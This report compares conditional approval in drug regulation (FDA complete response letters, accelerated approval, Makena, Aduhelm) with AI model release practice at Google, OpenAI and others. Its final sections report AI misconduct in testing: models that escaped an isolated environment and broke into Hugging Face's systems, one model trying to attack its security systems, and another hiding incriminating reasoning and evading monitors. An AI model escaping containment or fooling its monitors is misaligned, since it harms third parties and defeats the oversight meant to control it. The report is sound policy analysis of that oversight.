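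The new letter normally describes every deficiency that FDA has found, but if the data are plainly inadequate, FDA may send it without first inspecting the factory or reviewing the label. Some companies asked FDA to specify exactly what they had to do to win approval. FDA declined because it might know that a drug's formulation was faulty without knowing how to fix it, and agreed only to recommend actions "when possible". It also kept the right to raise new problems in the next round, since a company's answer to one deficiency may reveal another. FDA can still refuse a company that fixes everything on the list, so the list is weaker than a set of preconditions under OHRP's rules for research ethics boards, where approval takes effect once the conditions are met.

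FDA still partly distinguishes between applications that are near approval and those that are far from it. When a company answers a complete response letter for a new drug, FDA sorts the answer into one of two classes. Class 1 covers minor matters such as draft labels, safety updates and commitments to run studies after approval, and starts a two-month review. Everything else is class 2 and takes six months. This sorting is probably more reliable than the old letters, because FDA classifies what the company has sent instead of predicting how hard the remaining work will be. But it happens only after the company has done that work.

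### What outsiders lost

Investors, doctors and patients had used the old labels too. FDA treated the contents of its letters as confidential, so outsiders often knew little more than which kind of letter a company had received. *Potayto—Potahto?* (2008), published a month after the change, argued that the "approvable" label had at least shown that an application had some merit. Without it, investors had to rely on the company's own account and infer what its press releases left out. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Tracking Troubled NDAs* likewise predicted more confusion and less transparency for investors and the public.

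The rule also delayed some disclosures. Previously, FDA could reveal that an application existed once it sent an approvable letter. Under the new rule, it had to wait for an approval or tentative approval, unless someone had already made the application public. FDA acknowledged the delay but said the existence of an unapproved application was confidential commercial information.

Later figures show that applications receiving the single letter had different outcomes. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, reported on a study by the research company Datamonitor of 346 applications submitted after 1 October 2008. Of these, 146 received a complete response letter, and FDA had later approved 81 of the 146. Someone who knew only that a company had received the letter could therefore put its chance of eventual approval at little better than even. An accurate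 middle label would have been useful, but FDA's own description of its old labels suggests that they were not accurate enough.

In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 complete response letters with the companies' press releases that followed. The releases gave only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusal, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. The study supports the critics' worry about relying on companies, but it covered only the new letters, so it can't show whether announcements were fuller before 2008.

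### Publishing the letters

FDA could have answered the critics by publishing the letters. An FDA task force suggested this in 2010, but the agency did not act on it. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran FDA, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but then decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the staff time needed to remove confidential details.

In July 2025 FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, pointed out that all of them concerned drugs FDA had since approved and that most were already public. The release therefore changed less than it seemed to. FDA made a larger change that September, when it released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications. It also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, with trade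 secrets removed but the companies' names left in.

Companies may have become more open about FDA refusals. When FDA refused Disc Medicine's drug bitopertin in February 2026, the company published the letter with its own announcement. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports an analyst's view that biotechnology companies had not usually behaved this way. One company is weak evidence of a general change, but companies have a clear incentive to be open, since they gain little by leaving out a reason that FDA is about to publish.

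In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and FDA stopped releasing letters. The firm argued that the release policy went against decades of practice without adequate explanation (PharmExec, 2026). Dickos and Butler (2026) add in *CRL Release Update* that FDA had made the change without the usual public notice or request for comments. FDA confirmed the pause in July and then posted 14 more letters within days (Fierce Biotech, 2026).

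On 2 October, FDA published a plan for greater openness, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), which argues that selective company announcements risk misleading patients and investors. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) describes the plan as treating disclosure of the letters as a standing practice. Less than six weeks later, FDA appeared to have paused disclosure again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

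FDA promised to publish "promptly" but set no deadline and no consequence for failing to do so, a defect shared by many of the conditions that approvers set for developers. Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her co-authors have proposed a fixed period for publication, standard rules for removing confidential material, and a short neutral summary wherever the removals make a letter unreadable. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, notes that the European drug regulator already publishes an explanation when it refuses a drug.

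When FDA does publish a letter, outsiders learn far more than they did from the word "approvable", including whether the agency wants a new label or a new trial. Judging from a list of deficiencies how close a drug is to approval takes some expertise, so most people will still depend on somebody else's summary, but it no longer has to be the company's. A separate agreement of August 2026 lets FDA share nonpublic information with the US securities regulator, which can use it to check what companies tell investors even if FDA stops publishing letters.

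### Approval first, confirmation later

The 2008 rule did not cover obligations after approval. One commenter asked FDA to let companies start selling an approved drug with no further regulatory hurdles, and the agency replied that the request was beyond the rule's scope.

Some of the largest of those hurdles come with accelerated approval, which FDA introduced in 1992 for drugs that treat serious illnesses. Normally a company must show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, which can take years. For accelerated approval, it may instead show an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug, but it normally has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails or the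 company does not carry it out with due diligence.

This is a conditional approval with a post-release obligation, and it comes closer to passing OHRP's test than the Chinook's interim release did. FDA must find on the day of approval that a benefit is reasonably likely, and that finding doesn't depend on the later trial. The law openly lowers the standard for a defined group of drugs, but patients still bear the risk that the prediction is wrong.

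### How many companies finish

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined the unfinished trials in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). Two studies of cancer drugs, which received most accelerated approvals, describe more fully how the approvals ended. Beaver, Howie and their FDA colleagues published *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* in 2018, and Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff published *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* in 2024.

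| Study | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver and colleagues | 93 uses of cancer drugs, approved from December 1992 to May 2017 | 51 confirmed, 5 withdrawn, 37 still open |
| Inspector general | 278 applications for all diseases, approved from 1992 to 2021 | 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original due date |
| Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff | 46 uses of cancer drugs, approved from 2013 to 2017 and followed for more than five years | 29 converted to ordinary approval, 10 withdrawn, 7 still open |

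Critics can cite the inspector general's finding that about a third of the unfinished trials were late, while defenders can point out that the late trials came to only 13% of all the approvals. Neither percentage is a true failure rate. The first leaves out companies that had already finished, while the second includes recent approvals whose trials were not yet due and counts companies that finished years late as having kept their promise. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue.

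The study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff is the best guide to what eventually happens, because every drug in it had at least five years of follow-up. By then, 39 of the 46 cases had ended in conversion to regular approval or withdrawal, a much better record than the F-35's variances. But confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life in only 20 of the 46. FDA had converted 29, in some cases accepting another substitute measure, such as a delay in tumour growth.

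A drug can also stay on sale for years after it fails a required trial. FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in February 2011. The manufacturer ran the required trial in about 1,700 women, and the results, published in 2019, showed no benefit. FDA proposed to withdraw the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this and obtained a hearing. Makena stayed on sale until April 2023, more than three years after the trial was published.

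Sometimes a confirmatory trial ends before it can show whether the drug works. In June 2021 FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, and gave the company until 2030 to report the results of a confirmatory trial. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug, citing other priorities, and ended the trial. Withdrawing a drug protects future patients from an unproven treatment, but patients who had already taken Aduhelm will probably never learn whether it helped them.

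The inspector general's second review, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns in 3 of 24 Drugs Reviewed* (2025), examined how FDA had granted the approvals. Makena and Aduhelm were two of the three drugs that raised concerns. The review suggests that some problems with conditional approval begin when the approval is granted, before any condition could be broken.

### Starting the trial before approval

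Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry the trial it still owes and may find it harder to run. Patients who can get the drug from their own doctor are often reluctant to join a study in which they might receive something else. This is less of a problem if the trial has already enrolled many of its patients.

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, signed in December 2022, lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. FDA must specify the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and these may include enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and a company that fails to pursue the trial with due diligence breaks the law. The Act also sets out a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

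The law lets FDA make starting the required trial a condition of approval. The company still finishes the trial after approval, but it has to find the money, the hospitals and the first patients while FDA can still refuse to approve the drug.

FDA proposed a definition of "under way" in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial Is Underway*. Without one, "under way" could have become another disputed term, like "interim" for the Chinook or "full" for HealthCare.gov. Under the proposal, the trial should have a target completion date consistent with diligent work, the company's progress and plans should give enough assurance that the trial will finish on time, and the trial should have started enrolling patients. An outsider could easily check the first and third conditions, but FDA would have to judge how much assurance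 is enough for the second.

The clearest sign of an effect came in March 2024, when FDA sent Regeneron complete response letters for odronextamab, a treatment for two kinds of lymphoma. Regeneron said that the only obstacle was enrolment in its confirmatory trials. The company was already enrolling patients to find the right dose, but FDA wanted the confirmatory parts under way and a timetable agreed before it reapplied. Companies have been selective in what they disclose about such letters, but if Regeneron's account is accurate, FDA withheld approval solely because the confirmatory trials were not far enough along. It would have been much less likely to do so when it could only ask for such trials after approval.

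It is harder to say whether the trials will finish sooner. Many of the trials required for approvals since 2023 will take several years, so a count now would mostly cover trials that are not yet due. Some evidence from before the law is encouraging. Fashoyin-Aje and colleagues (2022), cancer specialists at FDA, reported in *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval* that approvals for drugs whose benefit went unconfirmed ended in about half the time if the trial was already under way at approval. Companies that start trials early may also be better organised or richer, so the early start may not explain all of the difference.

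The requirement can also delay useful treatment. If odronextamab works as well as the early evidence suggested, some lymphoma patients went without it while Regeneron enrolled other people in a trial. The law lets FDA waive the requirement where a trial would be slow to set up and patients have no other treatment.

### Binding conditions and advice

Before a company can test a risky new medical device on people, it generally needs FDA's permission for the study. *FDA Decisions for Investigational Device Exemption Clinical Investigations*, the agency's 2014 guidance, explains that FDA can approve the study, approve it with conditions or disapprove it. FDA can also approve a study in stages, letting the company enrol a small number of patients while collecting more data.

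A company with a conditional approval from FDA may begin enrolling patients once an ethics board agrees, and has 45 days to resolve the outstanding issues. OHRP, which belongs to the same government department, uses almost the same words in its guidance to mean that a new study must wait. A researcher who knew only one meaning could start a study illegally or delay one unnecessarily.

FDA is clearer about which of its comments bind the company. Reviewers often notice weaknesses that don't make a study unsafe but could make its results less useful when the company later applies to sell the device. FDA lists these separately as "study design considerations", and the company does not have to act on them. Without this separation, a company might delay a study to address optional comments or treat a binding condition as optional. A company that ignores the considerations takes a commercial risk,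 since FDA may find the finished study inadequate, but it does not break a condition of its approval.

### What carries over to software

Software approvers could easily copy this separation of conditions from advice by putting the binding items in one list, each with a test and a date, and everything else in another. Boscombe Down's recommendations for the Chinook mixed the two, putting a firm weight limit alongside a warning to take care with the navigation equipment.

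Requiring work to start before release would also work for software. If a company promises an independent security test within 90 days, the approver could require it to first sign the contract, give the testers access and agree on what they will examine. The test might still not be finished, but the approver can at least check that work has started while it can still refuse the release.

The long deadlines of drug regulation are poorly suited to software. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so a trial that ends six years after approval still tests the drug on sale. Developers may replace software several times in six years, and a late test of the original version would be of little use. A requirement to test software after release therefore needs either a short deadline or a rule about which later versions it covers.

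When an online service does badly in a test, its developer can usually repair it or switch it off for everyone within hours if someone is willing to act, whereas FDA spent years removing Makena.

The biggest difference between drug approval and software release is who enforces the conditions. FDA can refuse or withdraw permission to sell a drug, and outsiders can check whether companies met the deadlines it set. Most software has no such regulator, and no inspector general counts how many self-imposed conditions a developer has met.

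## Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable AI model at the time, to outside users and called it "experimental". Google had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its most powerful models. It published none about this one for 22 days, saying that an experimental model did not need it yet. No regulator enforced the promise, and whether Google broke it depends largely on when a model counts as released.

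### What Google had promised

Google made the first promise at the White House in July 2023, along with other leading AI companies. It agreed to publish a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the best then available. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

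Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising, among other things, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. The campaign group PauseAI singles out two other commitments in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Under commitment I, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and considers the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, it explains how governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks, "if at all".

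It was clear who was responsible for keeping these promises, but they lacked most of what makes a condition checkable. The passages on public reporting set no deadline, nobody could impose a penalty, and each company could decide for itself what counted as a release or a deployment.

### One model under three labels

On the first day, developers could use the experimental model in Google AI Studio, a programming tool, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it in the Gemini app (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 2.5*, 2025). Google opened it to all Gemini users before the end of the month, according to its round-up, *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025). TIME puts the number of free users at hundreds of millions.

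| Date in 2025 | Label | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | Opened the model to developers and Gemini Advanced subscribers |
| By 31 March | Experimental | Opened it to all Gemini users |
| 16 April | Preview | Published a first model card, a short document on how it had built and tested the model |
| 28 April | Preview | Expanded the card to 17 pages, with more detailed safety results |
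| 27 June | General availability | Updated the card again and referred readers to a full technical report |

The model changed little when Google moved it from "experimental" to "preview". The performance scores in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came from the experimental version and dated from March, so Google could have published at least that part of the card much sooner. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report only after general availability. The model was generally available by 27 June, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025).

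The labels also made it hard to say how late Google's longer report was. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) wrote that it appeared in late June, months after the full version. That is right if the full version came out in March. But on 9 May Google still described general availability as yet to come, so by the company's own labels the gap was at most seven weeks.

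### Google's explanation

TIME recounts a 3 April interview in which Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the missing report. She said that Google had already run safety tests, but that the release was experimental. Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves them, and publishes a model card at the production launch.

On this account, Google chooses when its duty to report begins, so it can postpone that duty indefinitely. Congress had also tied its deadline for the 737 MAX safety upgrades to an event with no set date, but the regulator decided when that event took place. *Model cards*, the list kept by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has no card for an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind notes there that it released that model only as an experimental one.

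Google's publicity was also hard to reconcile with a limited test. Three days after the launch, Google's *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5* (2025) opened with "This week, we released Gemini 2.5 Pro". When Google opened the model to free users, it wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

Outsiders could not tell from the "experimental" label how much testing Google had done. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the thin model card suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests, though he also considered it possible that Google had finished them and was holding back the results until it released the model to everyone. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports both theories, along with Google's reply that any suggestion of broken commitments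 was "inaccurate". A Google spokesperson had said on 2 April that the company completed internal evaluations before the release. That is probably true, but the public had no other evidence of it for two weeks.

### The parliamentarians' complaint

On 29 August 2025, 63 British parliamentarians, some from the devolved legislatures, accused Google DeepMind, in a letter to its chief executive, of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) argues that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". It asks Google to define deployment as the point of public access, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each model which governments and outside groups are testing it and when.

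Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Google also named three outside testers to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis), but said the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March.

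Google has a fair defence against the charge of lateness, because it published a model card and later a technical report, and the passages on reporting set no date for either. The campaigners accuse it only of violating the spirit of commitment I, and the words "as appropriate" allowed Google to go without an external evaluation. Still, an evaluation by the British institute that began after 25 March could not have informed the decision to make the model available on that day.

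The complaint under commitment VIII is stronger. Journalists asked Google in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer. Google did not mention external testers in the first model card, and mentioned them without naming any in the 28 April version. It gave a proper answer in August, five months after the release, when the information was of little use to anyone who had wanted to know in March whether to trust the model.

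### Does the label protect anyone?

A company has good reasons to release a model as an experiment. Users try things that its own testers don't think of, and the "experimental" label warns them to expect faults. The label may also discourage businesses from building important products on a version that could soon change.

The first argument works best when the release stays small because, as in the worked example at the start, a limited release reduces expected harm only if the limit holds. Google opened this one to all Gemini users within a week. It could probably have learned most of what it learned from them from a far smaller group. Google did cap how much each person could use the model, but such a cap does little to stop someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

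The second argument depends on what people learn from the warning. Users can infer from "experimental" that a model may make mistakes or change without notice, but not which dangers the developer has tested for. A model card is meant to provide that information. The warning also doesn't reach third parties. The Seoul commitments were mainly about severe risks, such as a criminal using a model to attack computer systems, and the victim of such an attack may never have opened the Gemini app. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who signed the letter, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when they hit pedestrians.

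Google's results were fairly reassuring. In the expanded card of 28 April, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and the parliamentarians' letter cites no harm from the release. But if the results had been worse, the public would not have learned of them until more than a month after getting the model.

### When the duty begins in law

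California has since put part of the voluntary system into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Google's plan to publish one full report per model family would therefore not be enough by itself. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

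SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Under that definition, a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro would count as deployed once subscribers could open it in an app, even if its developer called the release experimental, and the report would be due that day.

However, the law excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google could argue that an experimental release qualifies, since Doshi said the aim was to collect feedback and improve the model. The argument would be weak for an app with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom just want answers to their questions, and much stronger for a few hundred invited testers. The exception therefore depends on the main purpose of the release rather than what the developer calls it. Outsiders can judge purpose better because they can see who has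 access and how the company advertises the release.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with it. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and critics have already invoked the law against OpenAI over its framework. The ban gives some legal force to the promises a company makes in its framework, but it would not automatically cover Google's statement that it was "fulfilling" the Seoul commitments.

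*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A company still writes most of its own conditions, much as CMS did for HealthCare.gov, but an outside body can now punish it for misreporting them.

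The European Union's AI Act ties many duties to "placing on the market", which means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not people pay. A free experimental version in a company's app would therefore almost certainly count. Renaming the same model "preview" or "generally available" later doesn't change the date it was placed on the market.

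The Act does exempt research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so developers can still run a closed trial first. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Pro launched. Even if they had applied at launch, they would not have given the parliamentarians everything they wanted, because much of the required documentation goes to regulators and companies that build on the model, not to the public.

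### Google's practice by the Gemini 4 releases

Google was reporting faster by the end of 2025. It dated both the release of its next flagship and the accompanying *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) to November. That month it also published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme. Google said it would use early testers' feedback to improve the safeguards before opening the model to developers, businesses and consumers, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Doshi had described much the same process in 2025, but this time Google kept the general public out during testing. The restriction was important because Google planned to give trusted defenders a version without guardrails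 against cyberattacks, as Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported.

On 13 October Google described its safety work in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Argon's model card has the same date in Google DeepMind's list. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on external testing for weapons-related, cybersecurity and manipulation risks. The report is 217 pages long, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also accused Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

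It is less clear whether Argon was already "deployed" under SB 53 on 30 September. Google wanted feedback from its partners, which suggests that the exception for evaluation applies. But it also wanted them to find and repair flaws in real software, which is ordinary use. If that was the main purpose, a transparency report was due on the first day. The date on Google DeepMind's list may be the date of an update, so it doesn't show whether Google had published an earlier card by then.

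Google still uses the "experimental" label, but the safety information no longer always comes after the release. Google Cloud's page on a smaller model, *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*, gives the launch stage as "Experimental" and the release date as 3 April 2026. Google DeepMind's list dates the card for the Gemma 4 models to 2 April 2026.

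## How OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek decide on release

Several AI companies have written rules for releasing models. The rules set out how capable a model can become before it needs extra safeguards, and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their best models on their own servers, so they can change them or switch them off at any time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also lets people download its models, and it can't take those copies back. In December 2026 it published a policy on when it may keep a model to itself.

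### A threshold and a safeguard

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The twelve included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not DeepSeek.

The policies share a basic design. A company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests new models to see whether they are close to that threshold. If a model crosses it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft of the model.

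These safeguards are required before release only for models that cross the threshold. A company can therefore release a harmless model quickly and reserve the laborious work for a dangerous one. The drawback is that the company can now wrongly clear a model either by underestimating what it can do or by overestimating the safeguards. Underestimating a model is easy because a determined user may get more out of it than the testers did. What the company does when its tests are inconclusive therefore matters a great deal.

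### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three areas, each with two thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

| Threshold | Example from cybersecurity | What OpenAI must do |
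|---|---|---|
| High | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
| Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Have safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified what would be enough |

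OpenAI's staff run automated tests on each model that the framework covers and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. If the panel finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a separate report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions, such as limiting access to trusted users.

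The panel only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and appoints the panel's members and chair to one-year terms. Management can decide without the panel, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

This arrangement is better than NASA's before Challenger in at least one way, because any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation. A warning is therefore less likely to stay at one level of the company. But "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold, and the people who apply it work for the person who wants to release the model.

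OpenAI also kept the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay stricter than the competitor's. A company under commercial pressure could probably persuade itself that the added risk is not meaningful, but the announcement would at least let outsiders dispute that judgment.

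In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, the advisory panel may be relying on reports written by people with less time and independence.

### The three GPT-4 features

A board can reverse a management decision only if it knows about it. One troubling account of how OpenAI's board learned about safety approvals concerns the winter of 2022, before the company had a Preparedness Framework. At that time, a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, reviewed new features.

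Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after staff threatened to leave.

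Toner made a broader complaint on the record in 2024, saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm's review had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. That finding concerns the board's motives and doesn't establish what Altman said about the three features.

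Hagey's account is second-hand, and Altman may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. Either way, on that account, the board believed that approvals existed when nobody had given them, and one member had to discover this for herself. Senior managers at NASA similarly didn't know about a constraint that someone had waived. The simplest protection against both problems is to send the approver's signed decision straight to the board, so that nobody has to summarise it.

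### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous table

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, its published safety report, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but it applied the safeguards for High models as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had left out one of those safeguards, which concerned misalignment, and had therefore broken the ban in California's SB 53 on misleading statements about compliance. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

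The disagreement comes from two columns of a table in the framework. In the column of required safeguards, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity, with no further qualification. In the next column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its monitoring could undermine its control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

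The Midas Project read the list of safeguards literally. OpenAI read the two columns together to mean that a model needs the extra protection only if it has both abilities, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. According to Fortune, OpenAI admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the report it released with the model.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to the wording of the requirement, but OpenAI's has some support elsewhere in the framework. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if the model is also High in any tracked area. For cybersecurity, that entry would add little if every High model already needed the same protection.

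The framework's appendix makes the practical difference between the two readings smaller than it looks. One way to meet the standard on misalignment is to show, with tests of long-range autonomy, that the model cannot carry out a severe attack by itself. Even on its critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by testing for autonomy, writing up the results and having the advisory panel accept them. The two sides disagree about whether the company had to prove that the model lacked autonomy or could rely on its own belief.

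OpenAI's timing weakened its case. If it had published its interpretation months earlier, everyone could have treated it as a rule. Publishing it alongside the model it applied to made it look like an excuse. An open waiver would have been more honest if OpenAI knew that the requirement applied, but the company maintains that the requirement did not apply. Ambiguous wording may also help a company use SB 53's good-faith exemption, because bad faith is hard to prove when careful readers disagree about what a sentence means.

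### The first model to reach Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical abilities in a coming model called Astra. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the critical threshold in its framework, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. As of 18 August, it had not yet done so, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

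OpenAI did slow down, partly because in July two models it was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August but continued smaller training runs and evaluations.

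On a strict reading, this was less than a halt. OpenAI could reply that it was developing the safeguards at the same time and needed to run the model to test them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from turning the model into a weapon, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself. OpenAI published this standard for Critical models in the same post as its finding that Astra's safeguards met it. A standard published beforehand would have been more convincing, because nobody could have suspected OpenAI of fitting it to the results.

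Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some tests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

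However, one of OpenAI's safeguards was less dependable for Astra than for Sol, even though Astra was more dangerous. The company relies partly on other AI systems that read a model's written reasoning and stop the model if they find signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI published this finding on the day of release, whereas Google took weeks to publish its results on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

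OpenAI also attached an operating limit. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. A programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend this access to more defenders later. Everyone else got the model with tighter restrictions. Because the model runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can enforce the limit itself rather than trust users to obey it, though users may still get around the filters.

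### Staged reviews and the model that failed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a fuller system, in which a model now passes through three stages. Researchers first train and test it in isolation, with no live internet access for frontier training. Employees may then use it for practical work, and finally the company offers it to outsiders. The model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage.

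Release therefore comes after a series of gates, which makes sense for a system that can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a single decision just before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

The advisory panel and the board committee may not see all of these reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the panel and overseen by the committee, and this wording leaves management some choice about what to send them.

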